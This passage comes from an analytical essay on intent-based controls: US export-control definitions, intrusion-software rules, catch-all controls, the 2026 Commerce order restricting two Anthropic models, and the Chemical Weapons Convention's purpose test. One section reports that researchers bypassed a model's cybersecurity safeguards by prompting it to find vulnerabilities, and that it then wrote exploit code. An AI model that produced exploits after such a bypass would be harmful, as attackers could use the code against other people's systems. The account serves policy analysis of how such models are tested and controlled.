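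This arrangement shifts the burden of proof to the exporter. The government can classify a part as specially designed without showing that anyone meant it for a weapon. To avoid that classification, the exporter has to show that someone meant the part for another use, either instead of the weapon or as well.

Documents written during development are better evidence than later testimony, since companies usually write them before any dispute begins. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected the rule to give companies a reason to keep these documents for the life of a product. But a company that knows the rule can write them from the start to qualify for the release. If a part's real customer is an air force, the company would want to include a plausible civil use in the design brief and marketing plan. It wouldn't need to make any civil sales, because market share is irrelevant. Reading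 the documents together gives some protection against this, since a claim about civil customers is less convincing when a defence ministry's contract pays for the whole project. It gives less protection for pumps, radiators and electronics, for which a civil market is plausible.

A company could exploit release (b)(3) differently, by putting a military part into a civil product and starting production, since the definition sets no minimum number of sales. In both cases, the government can respond by naming the part on a control list, because the releases do not apply to an item that an entry covers by name.

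Honest exporters can have the opposite problem, because they may lack records of why a part was designed. Someone selling a twenty-year-old component may not know its maker's purpose, and a reseller or laboratory has to get the history from the original developer or another reliable source. Without records, exporters can't use (b)(4) to (b)(6), even if the part was designed for ordinary products. When commenters raised this, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a part truly developed for ordinary products had probably ended up in one, so (b)(3) would release it. That is a reasonable guess for a common valve, but it helps less when a part comes from a civil product that never reached production, or when the exporter can't find out which other products contain the part. Such exporters can ask for a ruling under (b)(1), but the Commerce, State and Defense departments all have to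 agree. The bureau conceded that many people would see the need for records as a "more aggressive control stance", but chose it because it expected more predictable results.

### What exporters objected to

The bureau received 31 comments on the 2012 draft. ION Geophysical argued that "as a result of development" meant the same thing as design intent, so exporters would still have to guess what a designer had wanted. Yet in the same letter, the company praised design intent as the bright line that had kept purely commercial goods off the Munitions List for decades. The American Association of Exporters and Importers wanted the definition to move further from design intent and closer to the features that give an item its military function.

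SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip factories, and ASML, which makes lithography machines for those factories, wanted to keep "peculiarly responsible" and drop most of the rest of the definition. ASML thought it made no sense to classify virtually every component as specially designed and then exempt some of them. Its American arm supplied parts for machines assembled in the Netherlands, and it warned that wider controls would encourage companies to leave the United States out of their supply chains.

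In the final version, the bureau instead removed "as a result of development" from (a)(2), the provision covering parts, and widened it to cover anything for use in or with a listed item. This partly answered ION's complaint, because an exporter no longer needs to know a part's history to see that (a)(2) covers it. But it also made more exporters rely on the releases, half of which depend on what the developers knew.

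Many comments were about small changes. The American Bar Association's international law section asked about parts converted from imperial to metric sizes, and about a rear-window defroster with eleven wires instead of ten or twelve. The Industrial Fasteners Institute described a customer who wants a longer handle on an installation tool. The bureau refused to let exporters judge whether a change was significant, because the same change can be trivial in one machine and important in another. But it did add the allowance for "equivalent" form, which is why the reshaped fuel pump is not "specially designed".

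The complaint about complexity has some force. An exporter may have to work through the definition three times for one part, once under the State Department's version and twice under the Commerce Department's. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the Commerce Department, wanted to remove or replace the phrase "specially designed" wherever it already appeared on the Commerce list. The bureau agreed that it should name more items outright, but the international lists on which its own list is based use the phrase extensively, and it expected the work to take many years. When it asked the public whether naming the components was feasible, it received four comments, two of which stressed the difficulty.

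### Intrusion software

A design test is much harder to apply to computer security software than to pumps or radiators. The civil and military versions of those parts are at least meant for different machines, but defenders and attackers often need the same software for the same kinds of computer.

In December 2013, after companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software". The entry defined this as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal operation to make it run outside instructions. The controls covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate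 with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

That wording also described everyday security work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove the flaw is real, and then sends it to the program's maker with an explanation. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, use software that generates and delivers exploits. Like the spyware companies' tools, this software is designed to defeat protections, and its development records would show that, but the owner of the computer has agreed to the test.

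In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the controls, which would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau planned to refuse licences for products that included rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. It received nearly 300 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Waiting for a licence would also give criminals more time to find and use the same flaw. The bureau said the rule would not cover published research or information about the flaw alone, but a software maker often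 needs to know how an attack works to stop it.

The bureau dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States went back to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 they narrowed the entry for tools from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control" of it. They also exempted technology exchanged to report and fix vulnerabilities or to respond to cyber incidents.

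The American rule came out in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It adopted the narrower entries and added a licence exception for cybersecurity exports, with limits that depend on the destination and on whether the recipient is a government. Exporters can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. The American control therefore depends heavily on the recipient and the purpose, because penetration testers and spies can use software with the same design.

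The original wording did not reliably stop the spyware trade either. The control was in force in Italy when the government gave Hacking Team a global export licence. The government revoked the licence in 2016, after a leak of the company's files exposed its customers.

### Could a general-purpose AI model be "specially designed"?

The phrase "specially designed" can work for AI software with a narrow purpose. In January 2020, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary entry for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. The phrase is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, and the one entry written for such models, 4E091, used a training-compute threshold instead. The current entry on tools for intrusion software is a useful test case for the phrase, because some models can write working exploits.

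An exporter would first have to decide whether a model is software or technology. Part 772 defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. The code that runs a model is a program, but the weights, which give the model most of its abilities, don't look like one. They might count as technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The bureau took that view in 4E091, where the letter E marks technology (D marks software). But it never enforced that rule, and the question remains unsettled.

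The answer matters because the releases apply to software but not to technology. For technology, the "required" test applies, and it covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level, whatever the developers intended. In the 400 MHz example, an engineer can separate methods D and E from the rest. A model's weights usually can't be separated this way, because the same numbers help it write both exploits and ordinary code. A round of extra training that takes a model past a controlled level would be closer to D and E.

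If the model is software, the exporter would start with (a)(1). The garage door opener escapes largely because of its short range and simple encoding. Like the opener, a general model can do something dangerous that its makers did not build it for, but the developer of a model that writes exploits as well as a specialist tool can't argue that its capability is similarly limited. The developer might instead say that the skill was a by-product of training on ordinary code, since the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2012 that someone must have done something during development to give the item its controlled properties. That defence would be weak if the developer had trained the model on security tasks.

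If (a)(1) does catch the model, its developer would turn to (b)(5), the release for general-purpose software. Training plans, marketing material and contracts would show that the company built the model for lawyers, programmers and students, with no particular product or type of product in mind. These records would be easy to produce and probably true. The release would not suit a version adapted for a particular military aircraft, because the Bureau of Industry and Security gives a component developed for an F-18 as an example of something that isn't general-purpose. But the developer would have a good case for the ordinary version, even if it were excellent at breaking into computers. The release was written for parts, which are dangerous because of the machine they go into, whereas the model is dangerous because of what it can do by itself.

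A general-purpose model could therefore be "specially designed" only in unusual circumstances, such as when its developer's own files show that the company built it to generate intrusion software. The release is easier to claim for a more general model, even though such a model may also have more dangerous uses. For hardware, the bureau said in 2013 that the government has to name an item on a list if the item is important enough to control regardless of its designer's intent. Doing the same for an AI model would mean returning to a capability test.

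## Export controls based on the end use and the end user

A control list covers only the goods its drafters thought of, which is how Melchemie could supply Iraq without a licence. An **end-use control** closes this gap by requiring a licence when the recipient or intended use is a cause for concern, even if the item is unlisted. Exporters often call such rules "catch-all" controls. They are awkward intent tests because the purpose that matters is usually the buyer's, and the seller has to find it out.

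### How the rules reach unlisted goods

The American catch-all controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's overview of Part 744 describes prohibitions on exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and for certain military uses. Other sections restrict exports to particular customers, most prominently through the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The rules on military users cover every item under the bureau's jurisdiction if the user is in Russia, but only the items in a supplement if the user is in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* points out that Part 744 can apply even to goods classed as EAR99, which are not on the Commerce Control List.

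Section 744.22 is the one that became important for AI. It grew out of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, a rule of January 2021. An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows that the item is for a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines the user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The end use covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military items in support of such an organisation. The bureau presumes that it will refuse these licences.

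Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) works in a similar way. It covers unlisted items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to notify to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. Under the American rules, an exporter who is aware of such a purpose needs a licence straight away.

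### "Knowledge" and red flags

Because few sellers are certain what a customer will do, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others. This makes it harder for an exporter to plead ignorance, which worked as a defence in the Iranian victims' civil case.

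The Bureau of Industry and Security gives no figure for a "high probability". Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but neither change is in today's definition. A seller who put the chance of a military buyer at 55% would have had "knowledge" under the proposed definition but might not under the present one. The reasonable-person standard would also have shifted the test from what the seller was aware of towards what the seller should have noticed, which is close to a foreseeable-result test.

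Exporters look for red flags, which are signs that a sale may not be what it seems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* makes looking for them the first step in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. Typical examples are a buyer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. An exporter has to investigate any red flag it sees, but can otherwise generally accept what the customer says. The bureau also warns firms not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from sharing information.

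It can take little to establish knowledge, as the case of Unisol, a camera exporter, shows. GW Thompson Law, a law firm, explains that the bureau inferred Unisol's knowledge from another company's warning, although the charging letter didn't address whether anyone at Unisol had read it. Exporters may face similar inferences when their products turn up in enemy weapons. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, advised manufacturers to expect regulators to use the "high probability" definition in such cases.

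### Front companies and resale

A dishonest buyer can avoid raising red flags by putting a respectable-looking company between itself and the seller. Suppose an American firm sells unlisted test equipment to a distributor in a friendly country, the distributor sells it to a trading company, and the trading company sells it to Russian military intelligence. The last sale breaks American law, which also covers re-exports. But the only seller who knows this is the trading company, which is part of the scheme. The manufacturer and the distributor may both have asked sensible questions and received plausible answers. Van Anraat used a Panamanian company in much the same way.

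Buyers can also try to evade section 744.22 by forming a purchasing company in a third country. Inside the countries of concern, the bureau's list of military-intelligence users gives only examples, so an exporter has to work out whether an unlisted customer belongs to a military-intelligence organisation. Elsewhere, the definition covers only the organisations that the bureau has named. A newly formed company will not be among them, so officials have to prove whom it is really buying for.

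The usual response is to have more parties check further down the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that banks check customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of firms that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. These lists come from trade data, so they identify a front company only after it has traded. They also put honest new businesses at a disadvantage, because a start-up can lack a history just as a front company can. The data-centre rule of November 2026 extends this approach to chip exporters.

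### When the government supplies the knowledge

Officials sometimes know something about a buyer that the exporter can't know, perhaps from intelligence reports. The bureau can then send the exporter an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports. Nine provisions of Part 744 allow this. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter has to stop and apply for a licence.

Before the letter arrives, the exporter must judge a customer's purpose. Afterwards, it only has to check whether a shipment matches the description in the letter, which works like a control list for one company. The government now makes the difficult judgement. Under section 744.22(b), it must find an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, military intelligence, but it doesn't need to show that any particular buyer has that purpose.

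These letters usually concern specific trades. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to named counterparties in China, often before issuing a public rule. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that Nvidia received letters about some of its products for China as recently as 2025. The government can issue the letters quickly, which helps when a shipment is about to leave, but because they are confidential, other exporters can't learn from them what the government considers dangerous.

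### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

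Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find.

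At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required a licence to export either model to any destination or to release it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. (American export law doesn't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.) HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* drew on a Bloomberg report about the letter's contents.

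Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One was section 744.22(b), the "is informed" power for military-intelligence risks. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the Export Control Reform Act. It lets the department set interim controls on technologies that are emerging or foundational and essential to national security.

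Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

### The return of the models

The government first eased the restrictions for selected users. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original restrictions.

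Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain kinds of request. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It initially restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations, while it discussed wider access with the government.

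Meanwhile, a customer had sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, filed its case in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports its argument that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers' firm (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

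### A rule about users, applied to a capability

Section 744.22 covers certain users in certain countries, but the June order applied to a Canadian programmer working on legal software as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick's letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The events around the order suggest that officials worried mainly about what Fable could do. The reported trigger was a technique that produced exploit code, and nobody has said publicly that a foreign intelligence service had used it. The remedy was a better classifier, which changed the model's behaviour for every user and gave no information about who they were. Yet Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited the "diversion risks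 now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls. Diversion normally means that goods reach the wrong person, but in this case the risk seems to have fallen because the goods had changed.

The partial relaxation of 26 June was closer to an end-user control because it depended on which organisation wanted access. It also let approved users have the version with fewer safeguards while the general public abroad still had neither version. That makes sense if the government trusts the approved users, but it is hard to reconcile with an order that began by excluding every foreign person, whoever employed them.

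The other legal ground, section 4817, may explain why the department thought it could go further than section 744.22 alone allowed. Section 4817 is about technologies, so it doesn't require a hostile buyer, and it mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control. But the technology must first be identified as emerging or foundational. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it.

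### The government's best case

The order's worldwide reach can be defended, because an intelligence service that wanted to use Fable would not register under its own name. It could open an account through a front company in a friendly country, or hide its location with a virtual private network. A ban limited to China and Russia would therefore stop mostly honest users there. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the order, uses the same facts to argue that export controls can't work on a cloud service. But if the danger was serious and immediate, these facts are also a reason to close access first and decide afterwards which users to allow back.

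Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for a finding of military-intelligence risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

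Speed is another argument for an "is informed" letter, because a general rule takes months to write and a working exploit can spread in hours. If Sacks's account is right and Anthropic had refused a direct request, the letter was one of the few tools that could take effect the same day.

Much of this depends on how dangerous the bypass was, because a prohibition based on capability is hard to justify if the same capability is freely available elsewhere. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also says that the government's testers examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting both findings, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts them.

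### Whether remote access is an export

Even a dangerous model falls under export law only if someone exports it. Fable's users sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, but never received a copy of the model. The government therefore had to identify something that crossed a border or passed to a foreign person inside the United States. Export law treats the second kind of transfer as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

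| Possible export | Whom a control on it would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at the weights | Customers never receive them |
| Outputs that help someone build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such outputs | Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't specify any outputs or controlled items |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has long treated remote access to software as outside its rules |

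A model's weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. Rozenshtein points out that controlling them could keep some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaws that worried officials. He also considers whether outputs could count as "technology" under export law. Detailed instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify, but a recipe or a contract clause would not. Treating outputs as technology therefore supports filtering particular outputs better than it supports banning use of the model. A ban on all access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

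Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology was not a release.

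The government could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, and might treat this as a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is good but not conclusive, since distillation may be more practical than reconstructing a large program. Distillation on the scale of DeepSeek's would still be a reason to restrict customers who send enormous numbers of queries, but Legion's developers presumably did not send that many.

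The House also treated remote access as a gap in the law when, in January 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Critics reasonably ask why the bill was necessary if the bureau already had that power. The bill suggests that the bureau lacked the power but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt, and a vote in one chamber doesn't decide what an older statute means.

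Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. The exemption would not have fit well, because Anthropic had made Fable widely available to use but had kept the weights secret. The company would have had to argue that public access counted as publication but that private access did not count as export. It negotiated with the department instead of suing, so it never tested this defence.

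According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the underlying problem is that a system for controlling things now has to control access to a capability. He argues that if regulators ask who may use a model and for what, AI companies have to monitor users and judge their intentions. A model provider would then be in the same position as the chemical seller, but it may have millions of customers and only a few seconds to assess each request.

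### Unequal treatment and the months since

Critics also objected that the department had singled out one company. R Street noted that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. Some suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that label on 25 September, while another case about it continued in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Neither case settles why the Commerce Department acted in June. Suspicion is hard to dispel when an order comes in a private letter, because outsiders can't compare the reasons for restricting one model with the reasons for leaving another alone.

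At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one. An ordinary licence application can involve the State, Defense and Energy departments, so an "is informed" letter can restrict a whole product with less scrutiny than a single sale would receive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security.

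He did expect the government to write more rules for frontier models, and pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June as the current framework. The order invites developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licence. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request the same month. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were withholding details of how the process works. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take the voluntary route.

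## The purpose test in the chemical weapons treaty

Export officials use a buyer's purpose to decide whether a sale needs a licence. Purpose has a larger role in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, because someone's reason for holding a toxic chemical determines whether it is a weapon. As The Trench, a disarmament website, explains, most toxic chemicals have potential civilian uses, and the treaty also has to cover chemicals nobody has developed yet. A list of banned substances would have dealt poorly with both problems.

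### Article II and a tank of chlorine

Article II(1)(a) of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the **general purpose criterion**.

The treaty starts with a capability test that has almost no lower limit. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose chemical action can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic one. On its own, this test would classify much of the chemical industry's output as weapons.

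The exception then excludes most of that output. It covers four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. The treaty doesn't list forbidden purposes, so the ban extends to any hostile use its drafters didn't foresee. American export law defines "specially designed" similarly, with a broad "catch" followed by exceptions called "releases". But those releases mostly depend on facts about a part's development or production, whereas the treaty's exception depends on the holder's current intent, which can change quickly.

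The type and quantity of a chemical must fit the permitted purpose its holder claims, so the exception does not depend entirely on the holder's word.

Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. It can kill, so it is a toxic chemical. A waterworks has a peaceful purpose, and its chlorine is not a weapon if the stock suits the volume of water it treats. If the stock would last fifty years and the manager can't explain why, the claim that it is for drinking water is no longer enough. If soldiers take a few cylinders from the waterworks to drop on a town, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as they intend it for the attack, even though the quantity is ordinary.

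Proof of a prohibited purpose usually comes after the chemical has been used. In 2021 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in 2018, and much of their evidence existed only because the attack had taken place.

The same article's design test for munitions also covers equipment directly connected with their use. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's treaty authority, describes the whole definition in terms of the maker's intent, but a sample of chlorine, unlike a shell, doesn't reveal how anyone plans to use it. Each test covers items that the other misses. Nobody designs an ordinary industrial cylinder to hurt people, so only the purpose test covers the chlorine inside it. A shell built to spread gas is a chemical weapon even when empty, because the OPCW counts each component as one,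 including those a state stores separately.

### What the schedules add

Inspectors can't visit every place that keeps a toxic chemical, so an annex to the treaty has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals its verification measures apply to. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", as an OPCW guide points out, and chlorine is on none of them.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes Schedule 1 as the most toxic chemicals known to have been used or considered as warfare agents, together with the key ingredients for the final stage of making them. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, is for chemicals that are dangerous, or important in making more dangerous ones, and that industry does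 not make in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes (OPCW, *Guide to Schedules*, 2018). Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry does make on that scale, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The schedules therefore take account of overbreadth as well as danger, since closely inspecting a mass-market chemical would burden far more innocent firms.

The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War, were not on any of the treaty's schedules when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. A second incident with the same chemical that June led to a death. The treaty's ban already applied, because the agent could kill and murder is not a permitted purpose. A state with a Novichok weapon also had to declare it. But because the agents were unlisted, a state that claimed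 to keep a small amount for testing gas masks did not face the declarations and inspections that apply to Schedule 1 chemicals.

The treaty's members closed this gap on 27 November 2019. According to TribLive, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the listing, and Russia objected at first but relented after making a proposal of its own. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, a chemistry group's website. It was the first amendment to the schedules since the treaty began, and it required members to declare these chemicals and accept inspections. The Wire mistakenly reported that "the ban on Novichok" would start within 180 days, but the same article quotes the toxicologist Alastair Hay, who said more accurately that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals".

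In August 2020, two months after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the substance resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. The purpose test also covers unlisted chemicals, so using one gives a poisoner little legal protection, but a laboratory can avoid routine reporting by working with chemicals just outside the list.

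Kelle argues that any list used to put a general ban into practice has this weakness. He recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document. Reaffirming the criterion would not have replaced the schedules, because inspectors need a list of sites to visit and the sentence in Article II doesn't provide one.

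### Tear gas in howitzer shells

Riot control agents, such as tear gas, were an early source of disagreement. The treaty defines them separately and forbids their use as a method of warfare. An American ambassador told the Senate in 1994 that, because of this separate definition, riot control agents were not considered chemical weapons. The law professor Abram Chayes, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the lawyer R. Justin Smith disagreed in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They reasoned that tear gas is a toxic chemical, and so falls under the general purpose criterion, because anything that irritates the senses or disables people for a short time also incapacitates them temporarily. Under the ambassador's reading, a country could fill any number of artillery shells with tear gas, provided it never fired them in a war.

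They then worked through the example of a stockpile of howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent:

| Permitted purpose | Could it justify the stockpile? |
|---|---|
| Industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work | No |
| Protection against toxic chemicals | A few shells for training troops, perhaps, but not a stockpile |
| Military uses that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare | No obvious use |
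| Law enforcement, including riot control | No, because howitzers have no legitimate police use |

The shells can be identified as chemical weapons without knowing what the country's generals were planning. The check on types and quantities works best in cases like this, where the item's form rules out every innocent explanation.

The purpose test works less well when the OPCW doesn't know how much of a chemical a state holds. Chayes and his co-authors noted that a state has to declare only the identity of the chemicals it keeps for riot control. A state whose police hold a hundred times the tear gas they could use would therefore make the same declaration as one whose police hold a sensible supply.

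The treaty applies a similar idea to factories, but with numerical thresholds. A production plant can count as a chemical weapons facility if it makes an unscheduled chemical that could serve as a weapon and permitted uses require no more than one tonne of it a year. The definition exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne, as well as declared and inspected plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of output. An official can check most of this from production records and market data. But low demand is only indirect evidence of a hostile purpose, and a chemical with a large civilian market will never meet this part of the definition.

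### Law enforcement and protection

Governments can also claim a permitted purpose that is hard to disprove. The treaty doesn't define "law enforcement", and Chayes and his co-authors worried that a state fighting a civil war might say it was enforcing its laws against the rebels. They proposed limiting the term to places and people over which a state has enforcement powers under international law, and excluding anything that would otherwise be a method of warfare.

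They also thought that police could rely on a chemical's toxicity only if it met the definition of a riot control agent, meaning that it was unscheduled and its effects wore off soon after exposure. They allowed one exception, for carrying out a court's sentence. The treaty doesn't spell out this limit. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemicals. Freeing hostages is ordinary police work, so a test based on purpose alone provides only weak grounds for objecting to what happened. The stronger objection is to the type of chemical, since a dose that quickly puts an armed man to sleep may also kill hostages nearby.

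In December 2021 the treaty's members decided, over Russian opposition, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. This moves the rule towards a capability test, because officials no longer have to debate what a police force was trying to achieve if it releases such an aerosol. But the decision covers only one class of chemicals and one way of delivering them, and it interprets the treaty without amending it.

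Protective work poses a different problem, because a laboratory that tests gas masks, protective suits or antidotes may need a real nerve agent, just as a weapons laboratory does. For battlefield weapons, the quantity is usually enough to tell the two apart. Van Anraat's 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol would be impossible to explain as a supply for testing masks. But poisoning one person takes a tiny amount, well below what a defensive laboratory can lawfully keep. The check on quantities therefore does little to prevent assassination, and Kelle asks whether members would be willing to create new tools to deal with attacks on individuals.

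Inspectors can count drums, take samples and compare records, but they cannot observe intent directly. When their findings leave room for doubt, member states have to be willing to pursue the matter, and they often prefer to do so outside the treaty's formal procedures. After the Salisbury poisoning, Russia suggested that Britain use the treaty's bilateral clarification procedure. Britain instead took its accusation to the OPCW's Executive Council without starting the formal procedure, and asked the organisation to analyse samples. Designated laboratories confirmed which chemical had been used, but its structure could not establish who had sent it or why.

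### The same test without inspectors

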